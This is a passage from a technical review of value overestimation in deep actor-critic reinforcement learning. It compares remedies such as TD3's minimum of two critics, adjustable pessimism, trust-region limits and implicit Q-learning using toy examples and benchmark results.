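In online agents with a high update-to-data ratio, early growth in the critic's values can show that correction is failing well before those values become absurd. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained SAC with wide critics and no normalization, and stopped any run whose loss or values exploded. Among runs that had the same settings and started out close together, growth in the size of the critic's values over the first 15,000 steps predicted which runs would later be stopped. When they paired a run that later exploded with one that did not, using four updates per step, the values had grown more in the exploding run in 78 per cent of pairs on the two-legged walker and 98 per cent on the four-legged ant. At 15,000 steps, the values in the runs that later exploded were typically still less than a hundredth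 of the level that triggered a stop.

Inactive units in the critic did not predict an explosion. On the half-cheetah with 16 updates per step, most units were inactive, but the critics kept learning and none of the runs exploded. Growing values are therefore a separate problem from a network's general loss of ability to learn, though researchers often treat the two as the same. Bu and colleagues measured the size of the values, not their error, so the result does not show that the actor drove the growth. Layer normalization slowed the growth and prevented the explosions on the walker with four updates per step, but it also lowered the agent's return.

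## Where each remedy interrupts the loop

If the loop causes the critic's value estimates to grow out of control, blocking any of its steps should slow or stop that growth. Each remedy therefore also tests whether the loop is the cause, but the results are seldom conclusive because most remedies change several things at once and most papers report returns in more detail than critic errors.

The one-state example shows what a remedy has to achieve. Suppose a critic's score for action 1 is always $\rho$ times its score $\theta$ for the stored action 0.5. With the actor at action 1, the target for the stored action is

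$$0.1 + 0.9\rho\,\theta.$$

Growth stops only if the ratio $\rho$ is below the boundary found earlier, $1/\gamma \approx 1.11$. In the original example, $\rho$ is 2. Layer normalization and unit-ball normalization alter $\rho$ by changing how the critic generalizes. The remedies in this section mostly don't affect $\rho$ and instead change what enters the target or which actions the actor can choose.

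Meeting this condition makes the critic stable but not accurate. If $\rho = 1$, the weight settles at 1 and the critic gives action 1 a value of 1, but always choosing that action has a value of $-10$.

### The lower of two scores

TD3 lowers the critic's targets, so it acts at the step where inflated scores enter them. It trains two critics with different initial weights, both towards the same target:

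$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q'_1(s',a'),\, Q'_2(s',a')\big).$$

Suppose an action is worth 10 and each of two critics gives it a score that is off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. If their errors are independent, the lower score is 9 three times out of four and 11 otherwise, for an average of 9.5. If both critics always make the same error, the lower score is 11 half the time, and taking the minimum does not correct an actor that seeks out those cases. The minimum should therefore help only to the extent that the critics' errors differ.

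Fujimoto and colleagues chose the minimum because the two critics in their earlier version, which also had two actors, were not fully independent. The critic that supplied the target sometimes rated an action even higher than the critic used to train the actor. With the minimum, the target can never exceed what the actor's own critic alone would give. The target may be too low, but they considered that much less harmful than one that is too high, because an actor avoids underrated actions.

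Two critics that generalize in the same way give little protection. In the one-state example with the actor at 1, suppose both critics use the original features and have weights of 1 and 0.8. The shared target is $0.1 + 1.8 \times 0.8 = 1.54$, which is above both weights, so both rise. The gap between them shrinks by a tenth at each update, while the lower weight grows almost as before. After 100 updates, the lower score for action 1 is about 4,070, compared with 4,950 for a single critic that starts at 1. Taking the minimum delays the growth by two to three updates.

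A second critic with different features can stop the growth if the target uses the lower of the two critics' scores. If the second critic always gives actions 0.5 and 1 the same score, it supplies the lower score for action 1, and both weights settle at 1. But the first critic still gives action 1 an inflated score of 2 and the stored action a score of 1, so the actor stays at the harmful action.

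### TD3's component tests

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates greatly reduced the overestimation that Fujimoto and colleagues had measured in DDPG on the simulated hopper and walker. To test how much this affected returns, they removed parts of TD3 one at a time and added the minimum alone to their retuned DDPG. TD3's other two parts are less frequent actor updates and target smoothing, which adds a little noise to the target action. The table gives the average return over the last ten evaluations of ten runs.

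| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without target smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

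On the ant, the minimum accounts for most of TD3's advantage. Removing it lowers the return by 80 per cent, and adding it to DDPG raises the return almost sevenfold. On the half-cheetah, TD3 does slightly better without the minimum, and adding it to DDPG lowers the return by 23 per cent, so overestimation does not always reduce returns.

The hopper is harder to explain, because DDPG clearly overestimated values there, yet taking the minimum alone raised its return by only 7 per cent. Adding it to the other two parts raised the return from 1,837 to 3,305. Lower targets may have been necessary on this robot, but they were not enough by themselves.

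Fujimoto and colleagues also replaced TD3's minimum with the two weaker corrections they had tried in DDPG. On the ant, the return was 850 with no correction, 1,092 when the current actor chose the target action, 2,446 with two actors and two critics, and 4,185 with the minimum. The corrections that had reduced overestimation more gave higher returns, although the published measurements of overestimation come from the hopper and walker. This pattern supports the causal account better than a single comparison would. But on the half-cheetah, the version with the current actor had the highest return, 10,307, even though that correction had barely reduced overestimation.

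Inflated values might do no harm on the half-cheetah for at least two reasons. If a critic overrates all actions by a similar amount, its slope can still direct the actor toward better actions. Overrated actions may also lead the agent to useful new experience. The component tests cannot separate these explanations because they report only returns.

### What pessimism costs

Bootstrapping spreads low scores as well as high ones, so a small correction at each step can become a large underestimate. For example, lowering every next-state score by 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ eventually lowers the critic's estimates by $0.099/(1-0.99) = 9.9$.

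Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, worked out when such a correction leaves no bias. They write the pessimistic score as

$$Q_{\text{low}} = Q_{\text{mean}} - \beta\, Q_{\text{sd}},$$

where $Q_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of the critics' scores, $Q_{\text{sd}}$ their standard deviation and $\beta$ the level of pessimism. With two critics, $\beta = 1$ gives the minimum. For a fixed policy, the critics can be exactly right only if they agree everywhere or $\beta$ falls to zero. In their experiments the disagreement never vanished completely, so a constant level of pessimism would leave a bias. If the average score is already too low, subtracting anything from it makes the error larger.

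The best level of pessimism also differed between tasks. In Nauman and colleagues' tests, a pessimistic algorithm did better on the humanoid and an optimistic one on the hopper, so they adjusted $\beta$ during training. Their method holds out a small share of transitions from actor and critic training, and uses them to move $\beta$ towards the value at which the pessimistic target best matches the critics' average score for the recorded action.

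They tested this on 20 locomotion and manipulation tasks, with ten runs of each. Their method performed 48 per cent better than their SAC baseline with two updates per environment step, and 27 per cent better with 16 updates and periodic resets. It also had the lowest critic error of the methods compared, so Nauman and colleagues link better returns to a more accurate critic. However, the method assumes that the average score is unbiased for recorded actions, which is doubtful because Brandfonbrener and colleagues and Hussing and colleagues both found inflated values for such actions. Withholding data also hurts performance early in training. The agent eventually caught up when up to an eighth of the data was withheld, but not when half was.

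Pessimism can also prevent corrective feedback, a problem that *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) calls pessimistic underexploration. When two critics score an unfamiliar action differently, using the lower score discourages the actor from choosing it, so the agent may never collect the experience that would resolve the difference. An upper bound that is too high instead leads the agent to try the action, and the resulting experience corrects the critic. But having the actor simply maximize an upper bound would bring back the overestimation. The paper also notes that TD3 and SAC add exploration noise equally on both sides of the actor's preferred action, including the side where the critic is already accurate enough.

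Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured underestimation in Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks that reward reaching goals and penalize hitting obstacles. They compared the critics' estimates with the discounted returns the agents earned. SAC and TD3 underestimated values in every task with the two simpler robots, while the results for a four-legged robot varied. Both algorithms generally performed poorly, especially with heavy penalties. Markowitz and colleagues argue that value errors distort the balance between rewards and penalties, so an agent may ignore one of them.

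### One critic with adjustable pessimism

Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, varied pessimism directly and measured both critic error and return. The algorithm, STAC, has a single critic that outputs two numbers for each action, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Apart from SAC's bonus for spread-out actions, its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\big(\mu(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma(s',a')\big).$$

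Training fits $\sigma$ to the variation in the targets for a given state and action, which comes from randomness in the environment and changes in the actor. $\sigma$ is not meant to measure how little data the critic has seen. Özalp argues that unfamiliar actions are worth trying, so a lack of data should not lower their scores. But for an action missing from the buffer, $\sigma$ is an extrapolation, as $\mu$ is, so it may not be large where $\mu$ is too high.

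The table shows STAC's final returns on the same four robots that Fujimoto and colleagues used, at five levels of pessimism with five runs each.

| $\beta$ | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,490 | 1,132 | 4,299 | 5,264 |
| 0.125 | 12,300 | 1,309 | 6,306 | 7,083 |
| 0.25 | 13,385 | 2,643 | 5,842 | 6,907 |
| 0.375 | 11,042 | 3,318 | 5,795 | 6,246 |
| 0.5 | 7,603 | 3,364 | 5,539 | 4,834 |

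The half-cheetah again did best without a correction, while the hopper's return tripled at the highest setting. On the walker and the ant, a little pessimism raised the return, but more reduced it. Özalp measured critic error as the critic's prediction minus the discounted return in test episodes. Raising $\beta$ moved this error downwards, as intended. Low returns coincided with overestimation at low settings on the hopper, walker and ant, and with underestimation at high settings on the half-cheetah.

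Changing one setting changed both overestimation and return, which supports the view that overestimation causes some of the lost return. The results also show that the right amount of pessimism depends on the task and not just on the robot. Nauman and colleagues' hopper, which did better with optimism, had a different task from the one in Özalp's sweep.

Özalp also compared STAC with a version that used the minimum of two critics. STAC scored higher on eight of nine tasks, but Özalp had tuned its level of pessimism separately for each task based on its results, while the minimum has no such setting. The comparison shows that a second critic isn't always necessary, but it doesn't establish that $\sigma$ is a better guide to overestimation than disagreement between critics.

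### A critic that does not choose the action

Another way to keep a selected error out of the target is to have one critic choose the action and another evaluate it. *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds this to existing algorithms. Two critics rank several possible next actions, with a deduction for disagreement. A third critic, the evaluator, helps choose among the top candidates and then scores the chosen action. The method caps that score at the average of the two ranking critics' scores and blends the result into the ordinary target, with a weight that falls when the critics disagree and returns to zero before training ends.

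Zou and colleagues tested the idea on a problem where each action $a$ had a known true value of $1 - a^2$, so the best action was 0. They made the two ranking critics overrate actions near 0.55, one by 0.45 and the other by 0.225, and made the evaluator overrate actions near $-0.55$. An algorithm that followed the first ranking critic chose actions near 0.55. Its bias built up over repeated updates when it also used that critic's score in its target, but stayed near zero when it used the evaluator's score for the same action.

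The deduction for disagreement, not the evaluator, improved the choice of action. At 0.55, the ranking critics' average score is about 1.04 and their disagreement is 0.225, so the adjusted score is 0.81, which is lower than the best action's score of 1. As in the one-state example with two different critics, removing the error from the target and removing it from the choice are separate tasks.

The toy problem places the critics' errors at different actions by design. In the full algorithm, all three critics learn from the same buffer and towards the same targets, so their errors may well overlap. On four simulated robots, CARE-VI had the highest mean return with each of three base algorithms, SAC, TD3 and TD7 (a descendant of TD3). On the ant, it raised TD3's return from 4,306 to 6,366. Its margin over the best competing method was sometimes tiny, such as 8,512 to 8,487 with TD7 on the ant,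 and each result comes from only three runs.

Zou and colleagues did not measure critic bias on the robots. Replacing the separate evaluation with the ranking critics' own scores reduced returns by 4.3 per cent on average, about the same as removing either of the method's other two parts. The returns are consistent with less overestimation, but the direct evidence of that comes from the toy problem.

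### Slower targets and weaker actor updates

Target networks and less frequent actor updates slow the feedback between the actor and critic. They should help if the critic's errors shrink when it has more time to fit its targets. Fujimoto and colleagues give this as their reason for updating TD3's actor and target networks only once for every two critic updates. A longer delay would give the critic more time but leave the actor with too few updates to learn well.

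Giving the critic more time to fit its targets does not help if the targets are wrong. Suppose the actor in the one-state example is at action 1 and the target network stays frozen until the critic has fitted its target perfectly. The target is $0.1 + 1.8\theta$, so the first refit takes the weight from 1 to 1.9. After the target network copies this weight, the next refit takes it to 3.52, and the one after that to 6.44. The critic's error relative to the frozen target falls to zero each time, so a rule that waited for a small training error before continuing would let the weight keep growing.

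The results of TD3's component tests are consistent with this limited role. Removing the delay lowered the hopper's return by 27 per cent and the ant's by 10 per cent, but slightly raised the half-cheetah's and the walker's. Removing target smoothing lowered the return on all four robots, by between 1 per cent (ant) and 28 per cent (hopper). Smoothing averages the critic's score over nearby actions, which can flatten a narrow peak before it enters a target. It helps much less when the critic's scores rise steadily over a wide range of actions, as in the one-state example.

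The actor can also use the critic less directly. Markowitz and colleagues revived an older update that does not climb the critic's slope. It samples an action from the current policy and changes the policy along

$$\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big),$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated value of the state. This resembles PPO's update, with the critic's score of the action in place of the observed reward. As with MPO, an overrated action attracts the actor only if the policy samples it. Subtracting $V(s)$ also cancels any error that is the same for all actions in a state.

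On Safety Gym, this algorithm largely avoided severe value errors, even though it used a single critic rather than the minimum of several. It also earned consistently higher returns than SAC and TD3, even when their networks were periodically reset. If the causal account is right, we would expect these results from a weaker link between critic and actor. But the algorithm also differed from SAC in how it encouraged exploration, so the actor's update may not explain the whole difference. The drawback is probably a noisier gradient. On ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which do not mix rewards and penalties, the algorithm did worse than SAC and about as well as TD3.

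### Keeping the actor close to the data

A penalty for leaving the data acts on the actor's move towards an overrated action. Suppose the actor in the one-state example maximizes

$$Q(a) - w\,(a - 0.5)^2,$$

where $w$ is the weight of the penalty. The best action is $0.5 + \theta/w$, up to the limit of 1. As the critic's scores grow, the pull away from the data grows with them, but the weight of the penalty stays fixed.

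With a penalty of $w = 100$, the critic's weight rises from 1 to about 1.31 and stays there, with the actor at 0.513. With $w = 50$, the weight has no stable value. It rises slowly for hundreds of updates, then accelerates, and the actor reaches action 1 after nearly 600 updates. The boundary between these outcomes is at $w = 72$. Even a penalty of 100 fails if it is applied after the weight has passed 4.25, because the weight then keeps growing.

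Yue and colleagues varied the penalty between 0.5 and 10 in an AntMaze experiment with Diffusion-QL. The weakest setting led to the same kind of delayed failure, while the strongest suppressed the divergence but prevented success. The weak penalty worked with layer normalization, so letting the policy choose actions outside the data was harmful only when the critic's values could diverge.

A limit on how far the actor moves avoids the weakness of a fixed penalty. If the one-state actor can never go beyond 0.51, the critic's weight settles at 1.22 from any starting point, because no growth in the scores can buy a larger move. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* applies this idea to robot policies that turn random noise into an action over several steps. The algorithm, TRQAM, measures how far the current policy has moved from a pretrained one and adjusts the strength of the restraint:

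$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(D - D_{\max})\big).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the restraint, $D$ the measured distance, $D_{\max}$ the permitted distance and $\eta$ a step size. The restraint tightens when the policy has moved farther than permitted and loosens when it has moved less.

The case for this limit rests partly on the paper's bound, mentioned earlier, for policies that weight actions by $e^{\beta Q}$ and a critic that is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. (This $\beta$ is the weight given to the critic, not a level of pessimism.) In full, the bound covers two measures of the distance from the policy that a perfect critic would give:

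$$\mathrm{KL} \le 2\beta\varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{TV} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{2\beta\varepsilon} - 1\right).$$

KL is the divergence used earlier, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. The paper overstates the second bound by describing it as exponential amplification of critic errors. By a standard inequality, the first bound implies that TV is at most $\sqrt{\beta\varepsilon}$. At $\beta\varepsilon = 0.5$, this bound is 0.71, while the exponential formula gives 0.86. The policy error can still be large, but the lemma does not show that it must grow exponentially. The lemma also covers only one improvement step with a given critic, so it does not describe how the error spreads through later targets.

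The experiments provide stronger support for a limit. In a task where a robot handles a can, the success rate of versions with a fixed restraint fell from over 80 per cent to near zero, and the actor's training loss exceeded $10^{20}$. TRQAM remained stable. An ordinary penalty with an adjustable weight also prevented this collapse, but it let the policy drift past the permitted distance, and success fell as the policy drifted. Across 50 offline tasks, TRQAM succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts, compared with 46 per cent for the best competing method and 35 per cent for the fixed-restraint method it is based on.

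These measurements show that limiting the actor can prevent a collapse, as the causal account predicts. They track the policy's distance and success rather than the accuracy of the critic's scores, so they do not show how much overestimation remained. The best limit on distance also depends on the task. In a sweep over four tasks, tight limits worked best, but in a puzzle with many more possible states, success kept rising as the limit loosened.

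### Taking the actor out of the targets

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) prevents the actor from influencing the critic's targets. One-step training also does this, but its critic evaluates only the policy that collected the data. IQL estimates the value of each state from the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones, and uses that estimate in the targets. The critic can therefore propagate the value of a reward back through good actions from different trajectories, even if the policy that collected the data usually chose worse ones.

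In the one-state example, the only recorded action is 0.5, so the target becomes $0.1 + 0.9\theta$ whatever action the actor chooses. The critic's weight returns to 1 after any disturbance, which gives the recorded action its correct value. But the critic still scores action 1 at 2, and an actor that followed the critic's gradient would end up at action 1. The policy must therefore also stay close to the recorded actions. IQL does this by imitating them, giving more weight to those that score well.

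If AntMaze failures come from using the actor's actions in the critic's targets, IQL, which leaves them out, should score much higher there than TD3+BC, whose actor stays near the data but still supplies the target actions. Yue and colleagues report that IQL averaged 63.0 over six mazes and TD3+BC averaged 16.4. In the four medium and large mazes, TD3+BC scored close to zero, while IQL scored between 39.6 and 71.2. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of the targets alone.

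A method can keep the actor in its targets and still succeed in these mazes. Diffusion-QL does keep the actor's choices in its targets, and its average over the last ten checkpoints was only 29.6. Its published scores, which record the best point reached during training, average 75.4, so the method seems able to find good policies but not to keep them. With layer normalization in the critic, the average over the last ten checkpoints rose to 80.8, well above IQL's. IQL's approach is safe, but its critic learns nothing about actions missing from the data, including better ones.
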